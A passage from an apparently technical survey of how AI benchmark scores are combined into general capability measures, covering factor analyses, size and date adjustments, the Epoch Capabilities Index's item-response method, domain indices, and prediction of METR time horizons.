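Hardy and colleagues attribute the MMLU-Pro result to knowledge, which larger models can store more of. Larger models gain on MMLU-Pro both through general ability and through something specific to the test. Studies that use it to measure the benefits of scale, such as Mertens and colleagues' study of 809 models, may therefore overstate how much scale improves models in general. This would fit with Mertens and colleagues attributing less of the best recent model's performance to scale on MATH Level 5 than on MMLU-Pro.

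Removing the specific factors and the effects of who submitted each model also changes which models rank highest. The general factor ranks the leaderboard's models much as the published scores do, with a rank correlation of 0.86. But of the models in the top 1% by published score, about 90% stay in the top 10% and only one stays in the top 1%.

### Adjusting for model size

Larger models score higher on almost every test, so a general factor could reflect little more than model size. To test this, Kearns fitted a logistic curve for each of his 19 tasks. The curve predicts a model's score from the logarithm of its parameter count, and its lower limit is the score expected from guessing. Size explained 12% to 52% of the variation in scores, depending on the task.

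Kearns then correlated the parts of the scores that size did not predict. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. The largest eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, which with 19 tasks lowers the first dimension's share of total variance from 62% to 49%. Models of equal size therefore still tend to be strong on most tasks or weak on most tasks. Some of the remaining correlation could reflect scale, because two models with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in how much text they learned from.

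Kearns also built a factor model that includes size, which he calls the structured capabilities model. Each ability depends on size and on a part that size does not predict:

ability of model *j* in dimension *k* = wₖ ln(nⱼ) + eⱼₖ

In this equation, nⱼ is the number of parameters, wₖ is the effect of size on the ability, and eⱼₖ is the remainder. The abilities predict the model's scores, which Kearns first corrects for guessing and converts to logits. Each task also has its own term for measurement error.

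In an ordinary factor model of the raw scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the common variance. In the structured capabilities model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was a proxy for model size and disappears once the analysis includes size directly.

His other results suggest a different cause. When he converted the scores to logits but left size out, the shares of the three largest factors were 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as with size included. The dominant factor disappeared with the change of scale, and adding size made little further difference. Kearns also lets his factors correlate with one another, so those correlations can still reflect a general ability even when no single factor dominates.

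Including size did improve two measures that weigh a model's fit against its number of parameters. It slightly worsened the measures of fit alone.

Scores on the three factors rise at different model sizes. The first improves among fairly small models and covers counting, simple formulas and recognising sentiment. The second improves later and covers logical deduction, sarcasm and judgements about causes. The third appears mostly in the largest models and covers tracking objects through several steps. Kearns interprets the factors as three abilities, but one ability could produce much the same pattern. Tasks would still group by difficulty, because easy tasks distinguish small models from medium ones and hard tasks distinguish only the largest.

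Larger models may score higher because they are more capable, in which case adjusting for size removes real differences in ability. Even a complete adjustment therefore would not prove that general ability doesn't exist. The adjusted correlations measure only whether a model that does unusually well for its size on one task also does so on others.

### Adjusting for release date

Developers of the leading closed models rarely publish parameter counts, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. For each benchmark he fitted a straight line:

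z = β₀ + β₁d + r

Here z is a model's standardised score, d is its release date, and r is how far that score is above or below the trend. Zhu then repeated the factor analysis on r.

Zhu wrote down four hypotheses and their thresholds before collecting the data, although the evidence for the timing comes from his own computer's records. One hypothesis was that adjusting for date would lower the first factor's share of common variance by at least 15 percentage points. The share fell 14.9 points, from 74.5% to 59.6%, so the hypothesis narrowly failed.

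The uncertainty matters more than the near miss. The 95% interval for the change runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7, so we cannot conclude from this sample that adjusting for date weakens the general factor at all. The result also depends on how Zhu counts models. When he kept one configuration of each model, which left 89 models, the first factor's share before adjustment was 90.2% instead of 74.5%, and adjustment lowered it by 24.1 points.

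Zhu based the threshold on a misreading of Kearns. He thought that adjusting for size lowered the dominant factor's share from 72% to 41%. He has since acknowledged the mistake but kept the threshold.

Krakauer made a similar adjustment with five older benchmarks and 19 models. Release date alone accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance in each benchmark's scores. The three adjustments use different measures, so the sizes of their effects are not comparable, but all three point estimates move in the same direction:

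| Study | Adjustment | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | Model size | Average correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Zhu | Release date | First factor's share of common variance | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Krakauer | Release date | First component's share of total variance | 90% | 77% |

In each case a large shared dimension remains. Some of it may come from the shared trend, because Zhu and Krakauer both fitted the trend with straight lines, which miss the curve that scores follow between a test's floor and ceiling. If several benchmarks follow similar curves, the parts the lines miss will correlate. Zhu acknowledges that he did not repeat the adjustment with a curved trend.

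### Why structural and predictive tests can disagree

Four of Zhu's twelve benchmarks imitate paid work: GDPval and one test each of command-line tasks, banking workflows and tool use. Zhu tested in two ways whether these four measure something the other eight don't.

In the structural test, Zhu checked whether the four benchmarks form a factor of their own after date adjustment. Under the rule he had set in advance, they do not, because parallel analysis keeps only one factor for the whole set. When he extracted three factors as an exploration, all four benchmarks loaded most strongly on the same one. However, that factor is not specific to paid work, since AA-Omniscience, the test of factual recall, loads on it more strongly than two of the four do.

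In the predictive test, Zhu held out one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. He compared predictions from a single index, the average of the eleven standardised scores, with predictions from three factors. He estimated the factors and fitted the predictions on four-fifths of the models, then checked the predictions on the remaining fifth.

| Predictor | Share of variation explained on the four paid-work benchmarks |
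|---|---|
| Release date and model size | 46% |
| Average of the other benchmarks | 77% |
| Three factors | 81% |

The three factors reduced the average squared error by 0.037, or about a sixth, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.055. The improvement was clear for three of the four benchmarks but uncertain for the fourth, which tests tool use. Using two, four or five factors also reduced the error.

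Both results can be right because the rules for counting dimensions require different amounts of evidence. For example, among the imaginary mathematics and coding tests from the discussion of rotation, tests of the same subject correlate at 0.65 and tests of different subjects at 0.33. The four eigenvalues are 2.31, 0.99, 0.35 and 0.35, so Kaiser's rule keeps only one dimension, although the example contains two abilities.

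If one of the mathematics tests is held out and predicted from the other three tests, their plain average explains 31% of its variance. Giving the remaining mathematics test more weight than the coding tests raises this to 44%. The second ability therefore improves the prediction, even though it is too small to pass the retention rule.

Likewise, the second dimension in Zhu's data failed parallel analysis because it was not clearly larger than chance could produce in a sample of 96. It may still contain useful information.

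A weakness of the predictive result is that it depends on the prediction method. Zhu's figures come from ridge regression, a linear method that keeps its weights small to avoid fitting noise. Another linear method gave nearly the same improvement. With two methods based on decision trees, the three factors did worse than the single average on all four benchmarks, raising the squared error by 0.18 and 0.23.

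A decision tree sorts models into groups and predicts an average for each group. With about 77 models to learn from in each round, it can only roughly approximate a straight-line relationship, and additional inputs give it more chances to fit noise. The tree methods were less accurate than ridge regression even when given only the single average, so the linear results deserve more weight. But Zhu had not chosen a method in advance, so the interval understates the uncertainty in the finding.

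The improvement also does not show that paid work requires a separate ability, because three factors predicted the other eight benchmarks better too, by an average of 0.048. The extra information therefore concerns the whole set of benchmarks. When Zhu hid one paid-work benchmark, the other three were still among the predictors. Hiding all four at once would test more directly whether academic benchmarks contain the same information, but Zhu has not run that test.

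A single index captures most of the differences between these configurations, including most of the differences on simulated paid work. Publishing the separate scores still adds information, even when a factor analysis finds only one factor.

### The general factor over time

A composite is easier to interpret if the dimension it tracks keeps the same importance and meaning from year to year. Krakauer argues that the general factor has kept neither. On four benchmarks, the first component captured 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among models from the next six months, and 64% among later ones. He attributes this decline, like the falling correlations described earlier, to specialisation.

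The last figure comes from four models, which can differ along at most three dimensions. The first component would therefore capture at least a third of the variance, and usually much more, even if the scores were unrelated. The table is too small for parallel analysis.

The comparison between the first two periods is somewhat stronger. With GPQA Diamond added, the first component's share fell from 92% to 77%, based on seven models in each period. Krakauer regards this drop as a real divergence between models because a shared trend has little time to develop within a period. But the first period lasted 13 months and the second only six, so the trend had more time to inflate the first figure. Parallel analysis did not confirm a second component in either period.

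Krakauer also examined whether the meaning of the general factor changed. He added models in order of release and measured how far the first component's weight vector rotated each time. On five benchmarks, the largest rotation, 6.4 degrees, came when he added DeepSeek V3. He interprets this as a change in what it means for a model to be generally capable.

One unusual model is a simpler explanation for the change in weights. Removing DeepSeek V3 from the complete sample rotates the weights by 5.6 degrees, more than removing any other model does. The change is also too small to matter much in practice. The old and new weights are 6.4 degrees apart, which gives them a similarity of 0.994, where 1 means identical, so the two composites would rank models in almost the same order. Krakauer's data are consistent with increasing specialisation, but they do not establish that the general factor has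 declined.

### One deep ability or many

A dominant factor describes how scores vary together but does not identify the cause. Burnham's two possible explanations, the "deep" and "contingent" worlds, both have precedents in AI. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any human and could do nothing else, which fits the contingent explanation. Early large language models learned to predict the next word of ordinary web text and then beat specialised programs at many language tasks, which looks more like a single deep ability.

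Psychologists have had a similar dispute about human intelligence. Krakauer cites Godfrey Thomson, who argued in 1916 that a general factor can arise when tests draw on overlapping sets of small abilities. Suppose there are 100 unrelated skills of equal importance, and each test uses 60 of them at random. Two tests will share 36 skills on average, so their scores will correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6. A factor analysis would find a strong general factor even though no general ability exists.

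Thomson's argument allows a middle position between Burnham's two worlds, in which training on one kind of task could improve others that share some of the same skills, without improving everything. Ilić and Gignac are cautious about their own general factor. According to Krakauer, they think the results justify describing language models in terms of achievement, meaning what the models have learned, rather than intelligence.

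Developers' spending is some evidence for the contingent explanation. Burnham notes that they invest heavily in specialised training data, including simulated work environments for particular industries. If improving one ability improved all the others, much of this spending would be unnecessary. He adds that training on such data might still carry over well to other tasks.

Hardy and colleagues found that models tuned to follow instructions in a chat format had much higher ability specific to IFEval (by 1.82 on its scale) but lower general ability (by 0.22). This suggests that a developer can raise one score without raising the rest, but the study compared different models, and the tuned ones may have differed in other ways. An experiment could test this by training copies of one model on different kinds of task and measuring which other abilities improve.

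Burnham proposes a test that outsiders could run without training a model. They would find a benchmark that measures something unusual, make sure that its questions are not in the training data, and check whether its scores correlate with the general dimension. If no developer has worked on the ability, newer models should still improve on it in the deep world but improve little in the contingent one. The main obstacle, as mentioned earlier, is that outsiders do not know which abilities the models have been trained on.

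Progress on familiar benchmarks is a good sign of progress on untested tasks in the deep world, but a much weaker one in the contingent world, because developers there have to pay for each improvement separately. Burnham sees no limit in principle to buying improvements this way, so scores could keep rising across benchmarks as long as developers have the money and data.

### Profiles based on what tasks demand

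Factor analysis infers abilities from how models' scores vary, so changing the sample of models can change which abilities it finds. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues make this criticism in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. In the results above, for example, the first factor's share in Zhu's data changed by almost 16 percentage points when he switched from 96 configurations to 89 models, and one release changed the direction of Krakauer's general factor.

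Zhou and colleagues start with the tasks instead. They wrote 18 rubrics covering logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, knowledge of particular fields and other demands. A language model uses the rubrics to rate how much of each a question requires, on a scale that starts at 0. One physics question might require a lot of quantitative reasoning but little specialised knowledge, while another requires the reverse.

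They then compare these ratings with a model's answers. For each ability, they plot the model's success rate against the level of demand and find the level at which it succeeds half the time. The 18 results form the model's ability profile. Adding a new model doesn't change the question ratings, so the older models keep their profiles. The scales also have room for harder questions, which helps avoid saturation.

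A profile can show that a new model improved on the last one in reasoning but not in knowledge, whereas a composite would show a single gain. Researchers can also use profiles to predict performance on new tasks, because they can rate a task's demands before any model attempts it. Zhou and colleagues tested this method with 15 language models and 63 tasks. It predicted success on individual questions better than methods trained directly on the question text, especially on new tasks.

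The profiles also depend on researchers' judgement in choosing the 18 abilities and writing the rubrics. Different choices could give a different picture of the same model. The ratings also have to capture what makes questions hard for language models, which may not be what makes them hard for people. Paquin and Jain's nine text features explained less than 4% of the variation in difficulty on MMLU, so plausible descriptions of a question can miss most of its difficulty. However, those features were simpler measurements than a rubric that considers what the question requires.

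A profile also doesn't settle whether the scores reflect one deep ability or many. If all 18 abilities rose together from one model to the next, the cause could be a single underlying ability, or the developer could have worked on all of them at once.

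## Placing models and benchmarks on one scale: the Epoch Capabilities Index

Zhou and colleagues' ability profiles require a rating of every question and a record of every answer. For most models, outsiders have only total benchmark scores, and different models have been tested on different benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) turns this incomplete set of scores into one number per model. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes a scale of general capability built from 41 benchmarks, on which models score higher if they do better on harder tests. Epoch AI estimates the benchmarks' difficulty and the models' ability together from the same scores, rather than deciding in advance which tests are harder.

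The method comes from item response theory, which education researchers developed to compare students who took different exams. An ordinary item response model, such as the one Paquin and Jain fitted to MMLU, estimates the difficulty of each question. Epoch AI applies the same logistic curve to whole benchmarks, treating each as a single item with a score between 0% and 100%.

### Comparing models that never took the same test

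Suppose that model A has taken only an easy benchmark, model C has taken only a hard one, and model B has taken both.

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | not tested |
| Model B | 95% | 27% |
| Model C | not tested | 50% |

C's score is lower than A's, but C took a harder test. Model B took both tests, so its scores can be used to work out how much harder. Assume for now that both benchmarks have a slope of 1, so one logit equals one unit of ability. On the easy benchmark, A's score is 1 logit and B's is about 3, so B is about 2 units above A. On the hard benchmark, B's score is −1 and C's is 0, so C is 1 unit above B. C is therefore about 3 units above A, although they have no test in common.

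B's score is 4 logits lower on the hard benchmark than on the easy one, so the hard benchmark is 4 units more difficult. If the easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0, the hard one has a difficulty of 4, and the three models have abilities of 1, 3 and 4. We can then use the curve to estimate the missing scores, which are about 5% for A on the hard benchmark and about 98% for C on the easy one.

The result depends on the slopes. If the hard benchmark had a slope of 0.5, the one-logit gap between B and C would represent two units of ability, and C would be 4 units above A instead of 3. There are seven unknowns (three abilities, two difficulties and two slopes). Choosing a zero point and a unit removes two, but four scores are still too few to determine the other five. A second model that had taken both benchmarks would add two scores and only one unknown, giving six scores for six unknowns. In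 practice the overlap has to be larger, because every score contains some error.

The overlapping scores also need to fall on the steep parts of the curves. In an early table from Epoch AI, five models have scores on both GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics test, and the mock AIME. All five scored at least 82% on GSM8K and at most 7% on the mock AIME. The mock AIME is clearly much harder, but scores this close to the ceiling or floor give a poor estimate of how much harder. A better estimate requires benchmarks of intermediate difficulty to link the two.

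### Why the scale needs two fixed points

The predicted score depends only on α(C − D), the benchmark's slope times the gap between the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty. Adding 100 to every ability and difficulty leaves the gaps unchanged, so the predictions stay the same. They also stay the same if every ability and difficulty is multiplied by 10 and every slope is divided by 10. These versions all fit any set of scores equally well, so someone has to choose the zero point and the unit, as Celsius did with the freezing and boiling points of water.

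In the first version of the method, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gave WinoGrande, the test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published index uses two models instead, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On the earlier scale these models had abilities of 1.81 and 2.65, so 0.84 units correspond to 20 points:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − 1.81) / 0.84

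GPT-4's ability of 1.60 becomes 125.0. Epoch AI's early table gives 125.7, from a slightly different set of scores.

Because the zero point is arbitrary, it makes no sense to say that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Differences between scores are more meaningful. According to Epoch AI, a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This holds only if the logistic curve is right for every benchmark.

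### The 2025 version

Ho and colleagues fitted the curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. About four-fifths of the 6,802 possible pairs of model and benchmark had no score. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own tests, which use consistent set-ups, and the rest came from outside sources, which often used different scaffolds for different models.

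With the zero point and unit fixed, this leaves 253 unknowns: 179 abilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes, minus 2. A program starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to make the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the quantity that this earlier method minimises:

Σ(predicted score − observed score)² + 0.1 / (M + 2B − 2) × (Σα² + ΣD² + ΣC²)

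M is the number of models and B is the number of benchmarks. The first part is the usual sum of squared errors. The second part, called regularisation, is a small penalty on extreme values. Without it, a model that scored 100% on every test would have infinite ability, because the logistic curve approaches 100% but never reaches it.

The fit uses no information about release dates, developers or training compute, but it still produced a plausible order, with GPT-5 at 2.65, o3 and Grok 4 at 2.51, GPT-4o at 1.77 and Claude 2 at 1.40. Google DeepMind funded the work and employs two of the five authors, and its models are in the ranking. Epoch AI owns the index and has published the code, so others can check the calculation.

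Ho and colleagues used benchmark totals instead of answers to individual questions, so they could include many tests for which nobody publishes those answers. But this makes a test's influence depend on how its questions are grouped into benchmarks. If someone split one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty, each half would count as a separate benchmark, and the same questions would have about twice the weight. The total from a test with 12,000 questions also counted no more than the total from a test with 50, although chance affects the larger test's total much less.

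The 2025 version had only a rough measure of uncertainty. Ho and colleagues changed one ability or difficulty estimate at a time and recorded how far it could move before the fit became 5% worse. A wide range means the scores constrain the estimate only weakly, but the range does not give the probability that it contains the true value.

### The current Bayesian version

Epoch AI has since replaced least squares with a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible values for each unknown instead of a single best one. The logistic curve stays the same, but Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds a description of how real scores scatter around it. They follow a beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities that lie between 0 and 1. If μ is the expected score, the standard deviation is

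2σ_b √(μ(1 − μ))

Here σ_b is the benchmark's noise level, defined as the standard deviation when the expected score is 50%. For a benchmark with a noise level of 10 points, the standard deviation is 6 points at an expected score of 90% and 2 points at 99%. A result 5 points below expectation is therefore unremarkable at 50% but a serious misfit at 99%, whereas least squares penalized both equally.

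Estimating the noise separately for each benchmark reduces the influence of tests whose scores fit the curve poorly. Scores may fit poorly because the test is short, outside testers used different set-ups, or the test measures something unusual.

A Bayesian method also needs priors, which are assumptions about the unknowns made before looking at any scores. For abilities and difficulties, Epoch AI uses flat priors, which treat all values within a wide range as equally likely. It estimates each benchmark's slope and noise level partly from the other benchmarks. The fewer scores a benchmark has, the more the method pulls its slope towards the typical slope of the others.

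Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its normalised scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9. Ho and colleagues required four scores of any size. The new rule is stricter because a score close to the floor or ceiling gives little information about ability. A model that qualifies keeps all its scores, but Epoch AI raises any score below 0.001 to 0.001 and lowers any above 0.999 to 0.999, since the beta distribution does not include exactly 0 or 1. A very strong model can therefore have many results but no ECI, because too few of its scores are below 0.9.

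The computer then generates thousands of combinations of abilities, difficulties, slopes and noise levels that are consistent with the scores and the priors. A model's ECI is its average ability across these combinations, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. In Epoch AI's list of past record-holders, Gemini 2.5 Pro has an ECI of 144.6 (90% interval 142.6 to 147.3) and o3 has 147.1 (145.3 to 148.5). o3 is probably ahead, but this is not certain because the intervals overlap.

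Epoch AI converts each combination separately so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. These two models therefore have no interval, and any other model's interval describes its position relative to them. This adds uncertainty for models far from both. For example, a model with an ECI of 170 is as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the true distance between the two fixed models were 10% larger than estimated, that model's ECI would be about 168, and if it were 10% smaller, about 172.

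### What the slope does

WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with coloured grids, have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4. Their slopes differ, at 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
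| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Between 140 and 150 on the index, the expected score rises by 47 points on ARC-AGI and 20 on WeirdML, so ARC-AGI is better at separating models in this range. WeirdML is better at separating stronger models. Between 160 and 170, the expected score rises by about 11 points on WeirdML, from 76% to 88%, and about 4 on ARC-AGI, from 95% to 99%. Steep benchmarks like ARC-AGI measure precisely but only over a short range, so an index that covers several generations of models needs either many of them at different levels of difficulty or shallower benchmarks, which cover a longer range less precisely.

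The slopes also help to interpret a small ECI lead. Near the middle of the curve, a model two ECI points ahead of another is expected to score about 10 percentage points higher on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope and about 4 percentage points higher on one with WeirdML's.

### How well one number reproduces the scores

If a single ability determined all benchmark scores, a model's ECI and a benchmark's curve would predict every score apart from random error. Ho and colleagues compared predicted and real scores using R², the share of the variation in a benchmark's scores that the predictions explain. R² averaged 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. If models' scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 25 points, the typical error is about 13 points at an R² of 0.71 and 11 at 0.81. The predictions are accurate enough to tell a weak model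 from a strong one, but not to choose between two leading models for a particular task.

These figures describe the 2025 version, and they make the method look somewhat better than it is. The method reproduced the same scores it had used to estimate the abilities, so R² measures fit, not the ability to predict new results. The sample also spanned several generations of models, which raises R² just as it raises the correlations between benchmarks.

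Models with nearly equal ECIs can score very differently on the same benchmark. In Epoch AI's early table, Falcon-180B and the much smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-7B both have an ECI of about 114, but Falcon-180B scored 54% on GSM8K and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 84%. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field.

Ho and colleagues found two benchmarks on which the errors followed a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its general ability predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic had worked more on code and Google DeepMind more on images. The pattern resembles the "Claudiness" that Burnham found with principal components,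 but he used essentially the same data, so neither result independently confirms the other.

The index also depends on which scores are available. It handles missing scores better than an average does, but it still assumes that a model would have done about as well on the missing tests, relative to their difficulty, as on the ones it took. If a developer publishes only its best results, the estimate will be too high. Epoch AI reduces this bias by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards that publish results whether good or bad.

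Training aimed at popular benchmarks is harder to correct for. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open models do more of it. If they do, the real gap between open and closed models is wider than the index shows.

### Why new benchmarks look harder than they are

Ho and colleagues placed the hardest benchmarks of 2025 well above the best models of the time, but thought these difficulty estimates were probably too high. A benchmark's difficulty is the ability at which a model would score 50%. Few models do well on a new, hard benchmark, so nearly all its scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve. With no scores near 50%, the method has to extrapolate.

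A small example shows how sensitive this is. Suppose a model with an ECI of 140 scores 2% on a new benchmark, and one with an ECI of 150 scores 5%. The logistic curve through these two points reaches 50% at about 181. Changing the second score by one percentage point moves the result a long way:

| Score of the model at ECI 150 | Estimated slope | Estimated difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.07 | 195 |
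| 5% | 0.09 | 181 |
| 6% | 0.11 | 174 |

Losing one point raises the estimated difficulty by about 14, while gaining one lowers it by only 7, so random errors in low scores push the estimate upwards on average. Faulty questions and tight limits on how much text a model can read and write also push it upwards, and both affected the early results on FrontierMath.

Someone who relied on such an estimate would expect a new benchmark to last longer than it will. As stronger models are tested, their scores fill in the steep part of the curve and the estimate improves. Because Epoch AI fits all the models and benchmarks together, the correction can also shift the ECI of older models that nobody has retested. For example, o1 was at about 141 in an early table and 142.7 in a later one, although the change of method and the new benchmarks may both have contributed. ECI values are safest to compare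 within the same edition.

### Indices for mathematics, software and security

Epoch AI also publishes separate ECIs for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For the first two, it keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's ability, using only the benchmarks in that field and the older least-squares method. A model needs scores on at least two of those benchmarks. A model with a Math ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general ECI of 160, but less well than that model on other tests.

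The general index includes almost no security tests, so to calculate the Cyber ECI, Epoch AI first adds 34 of them and fits a separate joint model. Some AI models have a Cyber ECI score but no general ECI score.

These indices show differences that the general figure hides. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that in September 2026 Astra had a general ECI of 166, two points above Claude Fable 5.1, and a record Math ECI of 170. But Fable 5.1 led in software engineering, 167 to 164. Alexander Barry, who worked on the indices with Epoch AI, reports in *Joining Epoch AI and linkpost* that Claude models systematically do better at software engineering and worse at mathematics than their general ability suggests.

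The indices cannot show whether models are improving faster at mathematics or at software, because the method gives every field the same overall pace as the general index. Take two models with general ECIs of 130 and 150. Suppose that mathematics scores rise sharply from the first model to the second and coding scores rise slowly:

| | Model at ECI 130 | Model at ECI 150 | Slope that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
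| Mathematics benchmark | 27% | 73% | 0.10 |
| Coding benchmark | 40% | 60% | 0.04 |

The general fit accounts for the faster gain in mathematics by giving that benchmark a steeper slope than the coding benchmark. When the method uses these slopes to turn the scores back into abilities, the models get 130 and 150 on both the Math ECI and the coding index, so the indices don't show the faster gain in mathematics. Epoch AI then fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on these scales too, which removes any difference in the overall gain between those two models.

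Comparisons within a field are still valid. The indices can show a sudden jump in one model's mathematics performance, or a developer's models moving from below their general level to above it.

### Four abilities and human test-takers

People are a hard case for a scale with one dimension. Most people solve nearly all the ARC-AGI puzzles and the ball-and-bucket problems of VPCT, but do little better than chance on GPQA, while many AI models show the opposite pattern. No single order of difficulty fits both. In 2026 researchers outside Epoch AI therefore built an extension with four abilities and included groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, as test-takers alongside the models:

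expected score = g + (1 − g) / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)))

Here g is the score from guessing, the θs are a test-taker's four abilities, the *a*s measure how much the benchmark depends on each ability, and d is the benchmark's difficulty. Because the formula adds the abilities together, strength in one can make up for weakness in another.

The researchers derived the abilities from the scores and named each after the benchmarks most closely tied to it: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks with tools) and "legacy" question answering (older tests). The four-ability model predicted left-out scores much better than a model with one ability. Some of that improvement may come from the human results in the data, which differ greatly from the AI models' results, so the comparison doesn't reliably show how many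 abilities the AI models have.

The extension needs stronger assumptions than the ECI does. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, an average of about six per test-taker, and repeated runs of the analysis found different sets of abilities. The runs agreed only after the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that each new model in a family probably improves on the last.

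In late August 2026, the best models were above every human group in scientific knowledge and reasoning, which may reflect breadth of recall more than skill at research. They were below the experts in fluid intelligence and roughly level with skilled generalists on agentic tasks. These last two comparisons are fragile because four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. In those runs, the best models were still below the average person in fluid intelligence but close to overtaking every group on agentic tasks. The human lead in "legacy" question answering means little because nobody has run the leading models on the tests that define it.

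### Anthropic's internal version

Anthropic has adapted Epoch AI's code. Its version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. More benchmarks should make the estimates for Anthropic's own models more precise, and internal tests can be harder for other developers to target.

Anthropic's version is weak where it links the internal benchmarks to the public ones, because few models have scores on both. It depends on those few models, just as the comparison in the example with models A, B and C depended on B. An error in their scores would shift all the internal benchmarks relative to the public ones. Anthropic's figures are therefore not comparable with Epoch AI's, even when both are called ECI, and outsiders cannot repeat the calculation without the private scores.

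### The latest scores

Epoch AI reports that GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by o1, lasted a little over three months.

In September 2026, Astra led the index with 166, followed by Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. By 23 October, according to Epoch AI's newsletter, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was level with Fable 5.1 at 166. Fable 5.1's score had risen two points in a few weeks without a new release. That rise is as large as Astra's lead over it in September, so a two-point gap is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

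Two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, now lead the index, and *AI #195* (Zvi) describes them as level. An ECI shows only how far a model is from other models, and no score corresponds to being able to do a particular job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested both on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and neither met the standard set for an employee.

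## Whether composites measure the pace of progress better

A composite can track AI models over a longer period than any test inside it. GPQA Diamond has little room left to measure improvement now that the best model scores 96%, while the ECI covers leading models from before GPT-4 to the present. Researchers have used composites and single tests to predict the length of tasks models can complete, to estimate how fast training has become more efficient, and to detect changes in the speed of progress.

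### Predicting METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Ho and colleagues did not include METR's software tasks among the 38 benchmarks in their composite, so they could use the time horizon as an outside check. They fitted a straight line between ability and the logarithm of the time horizon to about 60% of the models in METR's data, then tested it on the other 40%. They did the same with single benchmarks.

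| Predictor | R² (share of variation predicted) |
|---|---|
| Composite | 0.85 |
| GPQA Diamond, in logits | 0.75 |
| Median of 18 single benchmarks | 0.62 |
| FrontierMath | 0.97 |

Six single benchmarks predicted METR's time horizons better than the composite did, but each had at most 13 models in common with METR's data, about half as many as the composite had. FrontierMath's result comes from only about ten models, so a 60/40 split would leave about four for the test. Another 20 benchmarks shared fewer than five models with METR, too few to use. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², so its predictions were worse than giving every model the average time horizon. That is surprising for a test of software repair, but it could be due to chance in a small sample.

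The fitted line for the composite is

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

where C is a model's ability on the original scale. It gives GPT-4 a time horizon of about 4 minutes and GPT-5 about 3 hours. After conversion to the ECI scale, each doubling of the time horizon takes about 4.5 points, close to the 5 points that Epoch AI gave as a rough figure when it launched the index.

The formula has held up fairly well. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5.5 Pro had an ECI of 161.7 when it came out in April 2026. The formula converts that score to a time horizon of about 18 hours. The website Globaia lists METR's longest time horizon that month as roughly 17 hours, although METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable. The two figures may belong to different models, and the ECI has changed since 2025. Even so, the 2025 formula came close to a value six times its estimate for GPT-5.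 GPQA Diamond could hardly support such a forecast, because near its ceiling one or two more correct answers would greatly change the predicted time horizon.

The R² values are weaker evidence for the composite. Each R² comes from a different set of models, and the composite's set has only about ten. METR's data also span several generations of models, so release date alone would probably predict much of the variation, but Ho and colleagues do not report how well it does. The composite's clearest advantage is that it covers more of METR's models than most single tests do.

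### Estimating gains in efficiency

An efficiency gain is a fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Ho and colleagues estimated it with the equation

C = k ln(F) + b

Here F is a model's training compute, k is how much ability rises with compute, and b is the part of ability that compute doesn't explain, which the paper attributes to better techniques.

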